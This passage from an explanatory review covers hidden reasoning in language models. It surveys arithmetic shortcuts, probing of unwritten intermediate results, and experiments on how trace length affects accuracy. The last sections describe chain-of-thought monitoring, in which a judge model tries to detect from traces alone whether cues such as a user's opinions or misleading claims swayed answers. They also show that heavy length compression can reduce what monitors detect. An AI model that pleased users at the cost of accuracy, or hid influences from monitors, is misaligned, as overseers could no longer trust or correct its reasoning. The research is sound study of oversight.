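The researchers attribute this to a shortcut. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, a network can add up the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, and get 9 without calculating a or b. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, the same sum still gives 9, but the correct answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23. The network trained on equations in a fixed order did almost as well on problems with many subtracted variables as on those with none, so subtracted variables are not too hard for a network that calculates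 each step.

Large tuned models had the same weakness with subtracted variables. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for direct answers to three-step problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better than that on nine-step problems with none. This suggests that GPT-4o uses a shortcut, but the researchers didn't patch these models, so they can't rule out that it calculates the steps and makes more mistakes when subtracting a variable.

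The shortcut may also explain some of Yu's results. In Yu's example, 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 gives the answer without any of the middle values. Reordering the equations doesn't change this sum, and it had little effect on Lin's shuffled network. But it greatly affected Yu's Qwen model, so that model can't have relied only on adding up the numbers.

### How a trained network multiplies

Multiplication is harder to do in order because a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many pairs of digits in the question. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer network that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers through Deng's method of deleting written steps in stages. It got every test problem right. The same network trained on answers alone got fewer than 1% right, and a 12-layer version did no better.

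The calculation itself is ordinary long multiplication, one column at a time. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, then for column k

total(k) = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1.

The answer's digit is the remainder when this total is divided by 10, and the carry is the number of whole tens. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1, which equals 4, so the answer is 408.

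Probes recovered the column totals, which are unwritten intermediate results, much more accurately from the network trained by deletion than from the one trained on answers alone. The researchers also changed single digits in the question. In the first network, each digit of the answer responded to the question digits it should depend on, while in the second, the middle digits of the answer did not respond to some of the question digits they should depend on.

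The successful network divides the work between its layers. In the first layer, attention heads select one digit from each number, and the network stores information about the product of those two digits at an earlier token. When the network produces a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the tokens that hold the products it needs. For the third digit from the right, these products include a₂ × b₀, stored at the token b₀, and a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, both stored at b₂.

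The network appears to combine single pairs of digits. This differs from the method in the deleted working, which multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and kept a running total.

Bai and colleagues also traced how answer-only training failed. The network quickly learned the first two digits of the answer and the last one, then the third from the right, but it never learned the four in the middle. About 81% of its digits were right, but almost none of its complete answers were. When the researchers also trained part of the two-layer network to predict the column total at each digit of the answer, the network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working.

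Two layers were therefore enough for the calculation, but training on answers alone did not produce it. Similarly, a model instruction-tuned on bare answers may have enough layers to do the missing steps and still not learn to do them.

### Intermediate results in large tuned models

These networks were small and learned a single task. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for unwritten results in two instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). They used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which token scores highest. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training on the intermediate results, so it can't learn to calculate them itself.

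One problem includes the equations ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where ab and da are variable names, and asks for 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of such problems when it had to answer immediately. The lens results, averaged over 500 of these problems, showed the intermediate values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, all at the position where the model gives its answer. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared in the lens just before the token where the model wrote that value.

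This is evidence of ordered calculation in a model not trained to internalise these steps. The problems multiply variables, so adding up the numbers can't solve them. The result differs from Yu's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because Brauer and colleagues used a much larger model, a different kind of problem and a different way of reading hidden states.

The researchers then put filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards, between the question and the answer. DeepSeek's accuracy on these problems rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The intermediate values now appeared across the filler tokens in the same order as before.

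To test whether the answer depended on these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored states at the filler tokens from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different value for the middle variable. This changed DeepSeek's answer in about 35% of 409 pairs, and in 6% of pairs the new answer matched the problem the states came from. The filler states clearly influence the answer, but most of the changes produced a wrong number, and the model also gets information directly from the question.

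Internal readings can also show which step failed. Another task asks for the sum of two numbers the model must recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, the lens usually showed signs of both numbers but not of their sum. In those cases, the model had recalled the numbers but not added them correctly.

The team also tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with an empty reasoning block like those in Twist's training data. It solved 31% of the equation problems, and 46% when filler followed the empty block. A model with an empty reasoning block may therefore still have done intermediate work. All of these tasks have intermediate results that can be expressed in a single word or number, and the method might miss results that can't.

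### How much current models can do without a trace

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) measured the accuracy of 13 large models when they answered without a reasoning trace. The tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples with no working. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before each answer.

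| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
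| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Some of these models can do several operations without writing any of them down. Tang's two models from 2024 solved fewer than 10% of six-step word problems under similar conditions, though word problems also require working out which operations to use. The ability is also specific to the task, as Qwen3.5 gets almost every multiplication right but fewer than a fifth of the arithmetic problems. As in Deng's experiments, a model also gets extra forward passes while it writes out a long product.

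The scores don't reliably rank the models. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't control how each provider ran its models, and Qwen3.5's multiplication score was 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. Users of the GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 interfaces also can't write the beginning of a model's reply, which may have affected which responses the team could count. Opus 4.6's 30-point gain with filler warrants particular caution because the paper's abstract gives 13 points as the largest improvement.

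Filler tokens can improve a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't use them to work on the question. In one test of Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication accuracy when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. The model can't have processed the question at those positions, so the gain must have had another cause. The team also tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler, but neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning produced a benefit that lasted at test time.

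Other tests measure whether models can combine facts without writing the first one down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In results from 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Brauer and colleagues report that Gemini's 34% was with 300 filler tokens, and that it scored 18% without them. Greenblatt had earlier found that repeating the question could also make models more accurate on maths problems when they answered without a reasoning trace.

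A model may have seen both facts together in its training data and so not need to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a written reasoning trace, the models failed to combine two invented facts they had learned separately during fine-tuning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

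### Gradients in base and tuned models

None of these no-trace measurements compares a large tuned model with its own base version, so none isolates the effect of instruction tuning. Sun's probes covered both base and tuned versions of Llama, but they read only the position in a solution.

In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, Li, Li and Zhou (2024) compared five base models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They calculated gradients on maths and common-sense problems without updating the models. These gradients show how the loss on a training example would change if each weight changed slightly. For each layer, they measured the overall size of a weight matrix's gradient by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the gradient's singular values.

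Training on answers alone produced large gradients that varied greatly between layers, while training on detailed solutions written by GPT-4o produced small, fairly even ones. For one set of attention weights in Qwen2-1.5B, the average difference in gradient size between neighbouring layers on algebra problems was 17.3 with answers alone, 2.4 with short solutions and 0.6 with detailed ones. Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a response may explain part of this, since a long solution contains many words that are easy to predict. But length alone had no such effect when Li and colleagues used encyclopaedia text of different lengths.

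Base and tuned models showed the same general pattern. The main difference was that short solutions produced larger gradients in the tuned models. Li and colleagues suggest that such solutions differ from the data used for instruction tuning. This does not suggest that tuning made these models more likely to leave out steps, although the difference could be stylistic.

Another test, more relevant to unwritten reasoning, shuffled the answers so that every question had a wrong one. If a model had already worked out the right answer internally, a wrong answer should usually be more surprising and produce a larger gradient. With answers alone, gradient sizes for right and wrong answers differed by less than 1%. With detailed solutions, shuffled sentences produced clearly larger gradients than correct ones. Tuned models were not much better than base models at distinguishing correct responses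 from shuffled ones.

The result suggests only indirectly that these small models had not worked out the answers internally. Two gradients can be the same size and still change the weights in different directions. Gradients also describe how a model would respond to further training, not what it computes when it answers a question. Even a small gradient on a correct bare answer wouldn't prove that the model had worked through the steps internally, because a model that had memorised the answer would also produce a small gradient.

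## Experiments on trace length and accuracy

A shorter trace can lead to an equally good answer, because some written steps are repetition or unnecessary checks. Researchers have tested when length matters by varying the length of traces for the same questions. Models could drop extra wording with almost no loss of accuracy, but they became less accurate when they skipped necessary steps or stopped too soon. Almost all of the models had already gone through instruction tuning or reasoning training, so these experiments don't show whether instruction tuning shortens traces.

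### Why long traces are often wrong

A simple comparison of long and short traces can suggest that more reasoning makes answers worse. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in the third and fourth groups but only 44.4% in the longest. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest group, a few points below its best.

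Harder questions lead to longer traces. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), response length on MATH-500 rose with problem difficulty. Traces for harder problems also stated the correct answer more times before ending, so some of the extra length was repetition.

Failed attempts also tend to be longer, because a model that hasn't found a convincing answer keeps reasoning. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. After 8,192 tokens, 18.7% of its traces were unfinished. When they stopped these traces and took the model's best answer, 29.7% were right, compared with 59.1% for all questions at that point.

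Differences in question difficulty can hide a real benefit of longer reasoning. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and a model writes short traces for 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones, and long traces for the rest. It gets 95% of the easy questions right at either length. On the hard ones, it gets 30% right with short traces and 40% with long ones. Longer traces don't lower accuracy on either group, but overall accuracy is 82% for short traces and 51% for long ones.

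Comparing several responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of length on accuracy, because the model may still write more in attempts that go badly.

### Short and long versions of the same solution

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, dealt with this by comparing traces that followed the same plan. They sampled many responses to each question from 25 models and paired short responses with others at least 1.5 times as long. A judge model read both with the numbers hidden and confirmed that they took the same approach. The researchers then calculated

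Δ = accuracy of the longer traces − accuracy of the shorter traces.

For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the raw correlation between trace length and accuracy was −0.252. It fell to about zero when comparing traces that followed the same plan. The table shows Δ on MATH-500 in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging as a check.

| Models | Δ, original judge | Δ, Claude Opus 4.8 |
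|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Longer traces made little difference to accuracy in most cases. They helped some non-reasoning models more on GSM8K, raising accuracy by 7.9 points for Mistral 7B and 4.6 points for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off.

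A separate model labelled the extra text in the longer traces without knowing which answers were right. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer trace did better than when it did worse. Checks, such as putting an answer back into the original equation, were more common when the longer trace did better, most clearly in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A tuned model may therefore be able to stop restating the problem without losing accuracy, but it may become less accurate if it stops checking its work. The comparison could understate the value of checks, since it probably excludes responses in which a check led the model to change its plan.

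Wang and Reid also controlled the text directly by rewriting traces in concise and wordy versions with the same calculations. They hid the numbers so that models couldn't copy the answer, and had four models answer questions from eight benchmarks. The wordy version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but this count is generous because it includes any benefit found with at least one of two methods of checking that the rewrites matched. Both methods were available for 20 combinations, and they agreed on a benefit in 12. Typical gains were 1 to 4 points when a language model checked the rewrites.

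The median gain more than tripled in a harsher test that replaced every number with the same placeholder. Without its numbers, "3+5=8" contains almost no useful information, but "add 5 to the starting number" still describes what to do. Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test because the models would not normally write anything like the altered text.

They also padded concise traces with fluent but irrelevant text. The padded traces were about as accurate as the concise ones, while real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher across six models. Filler did help Brauer's two large models, but those models had no written steps to work from.

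### Stopping two runs at the same point

A model can write less and stay about as accurate without reasoning more efficiently. Suppose a model normally writes 1,000 tokens and gets 76% of questions right, and a new prompt cuts this to 700 tokens and 75%. If the model would also get 75% right when its original traces were cut off at 700 tokens, the prompt only made it stop sooner. If it would get 65%, the new prompt helps it get more questions right with the same number of tokens.

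To distinguish these cases, Carlon and colleagues stopped pairs of runs at the same number of tokens. They tested Qwen3-14B on the GPQA questions and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test. The model answered each question three times with its ordinary prompt and three times with a prompt that gave a token limit and asked for a suitable strategy. If a trace had finished before the stopping point, the researchers used its answer. Otherwise, they closed the reasoning block and took the option with the highest probability.

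The new prompt shortened typical traces by 12–17%. The table shows percentage accuracy at each stopping point.

| Stopped at | GPQA, ordinary | GPQA, token limit in prompt | MMLU-Pro, ordinary | MMLU-Pro, token limit in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 42.3 | 41.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| 2,048 tokens | 52.5 | 53.2 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| 8,192 tokens | 59.6 | 60.3 | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| 16,384 tokens | 60.6 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 75.7 |

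Only the 2-point gain on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens was clearly greater than zero, so the prompt did little to make each token more useful. But by 16,384 tokens, almost every trace had finished and accuracy was no lower with the prompt, so the missing text seems to have been mostly redundant. The model also did not follow the prompt's token limit closely. When the limit was 512 tokens on GPQA, only 1.9% of traces stayed within it, and the median trace was about 3,740 tokens long.

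A stronger instruction, to be "very concise" and reach a usable answer quickly, cut the median trace on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5% at 512 tokens, but by 1.0 point at 2,048 tokens, which could be chance. Carlon and colleagues split the gain at 512 tokens by which runs in each pair had finished. Each group's contribution is its share of pairs multiplied by its difference in accuracy.

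| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Difference in accuracy | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run finished | 61.9% | +4.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −7.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Both runs finished | 18.7% | −0.3 points | −0.1 points |

The instruction therefore made some runs finish sooner and also improved the answers from unfinished runs. Part of that improvement came from having the instruction in the prompt when the model answered. Restoring the ordinary prompt at that point reduced the gain in unfinished pairs from 4.0 points to 2.7.

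Carlon and colleagues compared the low, medium and high reasoning settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Finished traces at the low and medium settings gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort traces cut off at the same length. But this comparison favours the lower settings, because the high-effort trace is cut off wherever the lower-effort trace finishes. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the lower settings' advantage came from questions where they had finished and the high setting had not. There was no clear difference when both were unfinished, and the high setting could be more accurate when it had enough tokens to finish.

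Stopping a trace early can reduce accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.8% with its full traces. Ghoshal's small code models also lost accuracy when they hit a token limit. The content of the partial traces also affected accuracy. When Carlon and colleagues replaced them with reasoning of the same length from other questions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 17.8 points on average.

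### Requests for short answers

A request for brevity can have a much larger effect than it did in Carlon's experiments. In Tang and colleagues' tests, asking for only the final answer cut accuracy on reworded GSM8K problems by about half or more. The exact wording made a large difference:

| Added request | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| "A simple answer will do." | 93.3% | 94.7% |
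| "Please respond as concisely as you can." | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| "Answer directly, no thinking required." | 38.6% | 87.0% |
| "Just tell me the result." | 38.4% | 39.6% |

Accuracy fell least on two-step problems, where the models still solved about 70% when asked for only the final answer. The drop also depended on the subject. The same request halved Llama's accuracy on the original GSM8K, but lowered it only from 84.3% to 72.8% on science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that relies more on recall.

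Another test gives some evidence that the models were guessing. Tang and colleagues turned the reworded problems into multiple-choice questions and presented the four options in all 24 orders. A model that works out the answer should choose the same one each time. When asked for only the final answer, both models chose option B too often, and Llama chose the same answer in every order on only about 20% of questions. The bias towards B disappeared when the models could write freely. This fits omission better than internalisation, at least for the questions on which the answers kept changing.

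Tang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a system message, an instruction placed before the user's request, directing the model to apologise for not giving a short answer and then solve the problem step by step. It raised GSM8K accuracy to 91.1% for Llama and 95.4% for Qwen. With only "Let's think step by step" as the system message, accuracy was 50.3% for Llama and 42.5% for Qwen, because the models had no instruction for handling the conflicting request.

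The second remedy was to fine-tune the models on responses of this kind. The researchers generated eight candidates per problem with the system message, and a judge model removed those that skipped steps or contradicted themselves. They then trained each model on the remaining responses without the system message. Llama's accuracy on MATH rose from 43.6% to 72.0%, close to the 72.8% it scored without a request for a short answer. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 16.3% to 30.1%, far below its usual 51.9%.

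Both remedies work by bringing back the written steps, so the user doesn't get the short answer they asked for. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they put accuracy ahead of following instructions.

### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

Traces can also become shorter when nobody asks for brevity. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and after an unrelated problem in the same conversation. The problems came from GPQA Diamond and IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

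| Model and test | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 28,771 (74.5%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 17,404 (67.0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B, olympiad | 9,240 (72.7%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 7,530 (71.0%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad | 24,180 (73.8%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 19,831 (69.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad | 23,090 (82.8%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 21,693 (82.5%) |
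| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | 29,615 (74.8%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GPQA | 12,364 (85.1%) | 6,939 (82.1%) | 4,722 (83.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B, GPQA | 3,638 (84.1%) | 2,047 (82.6%) | 1,353 (78.5%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 10,762 (78.3%) | 3,711 (57.6%) | 4,476 (72.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 12,927 (89.6%) | 10,922 (89.6%) | 3,334 (88.7%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 11,121 (81.6%) | 7,619 (78.0%) | 4,669 (73.2%) |

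Traces were shorter in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but the size of the reduction didn't predict the loss of accuracy. Gemini wrote 74% less on GPQA when the question came after an earlier problem, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, while gpt-oss wrote 66% less when the question came after Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points.

The traces were shorter mainly because the model did less checking and reconsidering after it first stated a possible answer. On MATH-500, adding Shakespeare's plays to the prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's average trace from 4,689 tokens to 2,545, but the first possible answer appeared at almost the same place, after 574 tokens with the problem alone and 516 with the plays.

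To see whether the surrounding text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when it was given the problem alone and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text were included. The earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the irrelevant text must have made the model more likely to stop.

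The change in length depended on how the model had been trained. Rodionov and colleagues tested several versions of Olmo 3 7B on MATH-500:

| Version | Problem alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 925 (91.2%) | 1,162 (89.8%) |
| Think, after supervised training | 2,671 (94.5%) | 1,908 (91.4%) |
| Think, after preference training | 3,051 (93.5%) | 2,437 (91.0%) |
| Think, final | 3,664 (95.2%) | 2,859 (93.2%) |

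The shortening was already present after supervised training on reasoning traces, and it remained through the later stages. The instruct model, by contrast, wrote more after Shakespeare, although its figures count the whole response. The experiment didn't include the base model, so it can't show whether the effect began earlier.

Shorter traces also don't fully explain the lower accuracy. Fine-tuning the supervised Think model on reasoning examples with irrelevant text added lengthened its traces on problems preceded by Shakespeare from 1,908 to 2,806 tokens, close to their usual length. But its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower than with the problem alone, compared with 3.1 points lower before fine-tuning. After a long conversation, its traces grew from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, but the accuracy gap widened from 5.4 to 6.3 points. Irrelevant text seems to make reasoning worse as well as shorter.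 Instruction tuning could do the same, so a fall in both length and accuracy wouldn't prove that the missing steps caused the errors.

### Which questions need a longer trace

Shortening a trace is most likely to remove redundancy when the model has already reached the right answer and is restating it, and most likely to reduce accuracy when the model still has necessary steps to write or a mistake to find. The effect depends partly on the difficulty of the question. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, Shakespeare reduced accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

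He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, examined this with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each response with the correct responses to the same question:

z = (length − mean length of correct responses) / standard deviation of those lengths.

Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, or no more than 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when z was near or slightly below zero, and was lower for much shorter and much longer responses. The method may exaggerate this pattern because it defines z so that correct responses fall around zero, and because accuracy has less room to vary on very easy or very hard questions.

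He and colleagues then trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty proportional to length. Qwen3-1.7B's traces became shorter at every level of difficulty, and its accuracy rose on many questions that it had solved between 25% and 50% of the time before. The researchers suggest that extra steps had been leading the model away from correct answers. But the shorter traces may not have caused the gain, because the reward also trained the model to be correct, and scores on questions selected for low scores tend to rise on a second test.

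Despite the penalty, Qwen3-4B's average trace grew longer again as training continued, mainly because its wrong answers became longer. He et al. suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Rewarding longer traces instead added text that became increasingly repetitive later in training.

An alternative method decides separately for each question whether to reward or penalise length. During training, it compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the model's responses with that of the longer half. It penalises length if the shorter half is more accurate, rewards length if the longer half is, and does neither if they are equally accurate. After training with this method, Qwen3-4B wrote up to 37% fewer tokens on average than before.

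## Experiments on whether a shorter trace still explains the answer

A model can keep its accuracy with a shorter trace, but the trace may reveal less about how the model reached its answer. Researchers test a trace's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what determined the answer, and its monitorability, which is how well someone who reads only the trace can detect a particular influence on the answer, such as a hint.

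A trace can have high monitorability and still explain the model's decisions poorly. For example, a model that screens job applicants might write, "The applicant knows the manager, so I'll recommend her." A reader checking for favouritism will spot it at once, so monitorability is high. But if the model recommends only some of the manager's friends, for reasons it never writes down, the reader can't reliably predict its next decision from the trace.

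### Three kinds of pressure on length

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness and monitorability before and after training models to write less. They trained three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Olmo3-7B-Think) with RLVR on 2,223 competition maths problems. In the formulas below, |y| is the length of response y in tokens, and C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

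A method called ThinkPrune cuts off every response at L tokens before grading it:

reward = C(first L tokens of y).

A response that finishes in time earns the same reward at any length, so only longer responses come under pressure.

L1 puts a target of b tokens in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = C(y) − α × | b − |y| |,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

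The group length penalty compares each response with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (|y| − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct response earns 1 + βλ, and a wrong one earns β × min(0, λ), where β sets the weight of the length term. If three attempts have 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, their values of λ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A correct 400-token response earns a bonus, but a wrong one earns nothing for being short. Because λ compares the attempts with each other, the reward still favors shorter responses when all the attempts are already brief.

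### Predicting the next answer

Nobody can read a model's full decision process, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps another model predict its behaviour. The predictor might see a description of a patient and the first model's answer about whether she has diabetes. It then predicts that model's answer for a similar patient, once without the trace and once with it. If its accuracy is p₀ without the trace and p₁ with it, the score is

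faithfulness = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Traces from the original Olmo model raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement. These figures combine results from three predictors and seven datasets, most of which involve a judgement about a person, such as whether an employee will leave.

The table gives the faithfulness score as a percentage, with the model's consistency in brackets. Consistency is the share of ten sampled answers to each question that matched the most common answer.

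| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| Group length penalty | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

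Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter traces were not always less faithful. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, to about 350 tokens, while its faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The 95% intervals overlap, so the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of a loss. Olmo's traces with the 3,000-token target were nearly three times as long as Qwen3-8B's, yet its score fell by 18 points. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

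A model's consistency limits how well anyone can predict it. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right only 60% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, the group length penalty lowered the highest achievable faithfulness score from 64.0% to 49.2%. If its traces had stayed equally useful relative to that maximum, the score would still have dropped by about 7.6 points, roughly four-fifths of the actual drop. The lower maximum explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. For Qwen3-4B with the two shorter L1 targets, however, it explains only about a quarter, so most of that loss came from traces that helped the predictors less.

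Olmo's answers about diabetes became less consistent after L1 training with the 1,000-token target. The original model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its traces cited glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its traces still presented a prediabetic glucose level as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. On other datasets, training made some models more consistent, and their scores rose by 10 to 20 points.

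An inconsistent model gets a low score even if each trace accurately describes the attempt that produced it. Most of the decline is therefore not evidence that shorter traces left out more of the reasoning or that the reasoning moved inside the model.

The traces did get worse in one group of cases, where the model gave different answers to the two related questions. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo answered no for the first and yes for the second. Its trace for the first patient discounted genetic risk and gave glucose as the deciding factor, so all three predictors expected another no. Without the trace, all three correctly predicted yes. In such cases, traces already lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points before the length training. Afterwards, they lowered it by a further 3 to 8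 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Whether a reader can still spot an influence

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the prompt and had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge from the trace alone whether the cue had influenced the answer. The difficulty is that a model may have given the cued answer anyway. If it does so with probability q₀ without the cue and q₁ with it, the share of cued answers that the cue explains is at least

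r = (q₁ − q₀) / q₁.

The monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags at least this share. Its overall score is

monitorability = min(1, f / r) × √(n₀ × n₁),

where f is the share of cued answers that it flags. The other two terms are the shares it correctly leaves unflagged, n₀ among responses without the cue and n₁ among responses that saw the cue but gave a different answer. Suppose a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50%, so r is 0.6. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers and raises false alarms 10% of the time in both other groups scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

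One set of cues revealed the user's opinions to test whether the model would adjust its advice to please the user. Monitorability with these cues never fell by more than 0.08, although traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views, since reporting this kind of influence takes only a sentence.

The other cues added misleading claims to medical questions, for example that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with the 512-token target, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.87 to 0.62. The amount of compression predicted the loss better than the final length did. Olmo's traces with the 512-token target were longer than Qwen3-8B's under ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and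 Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

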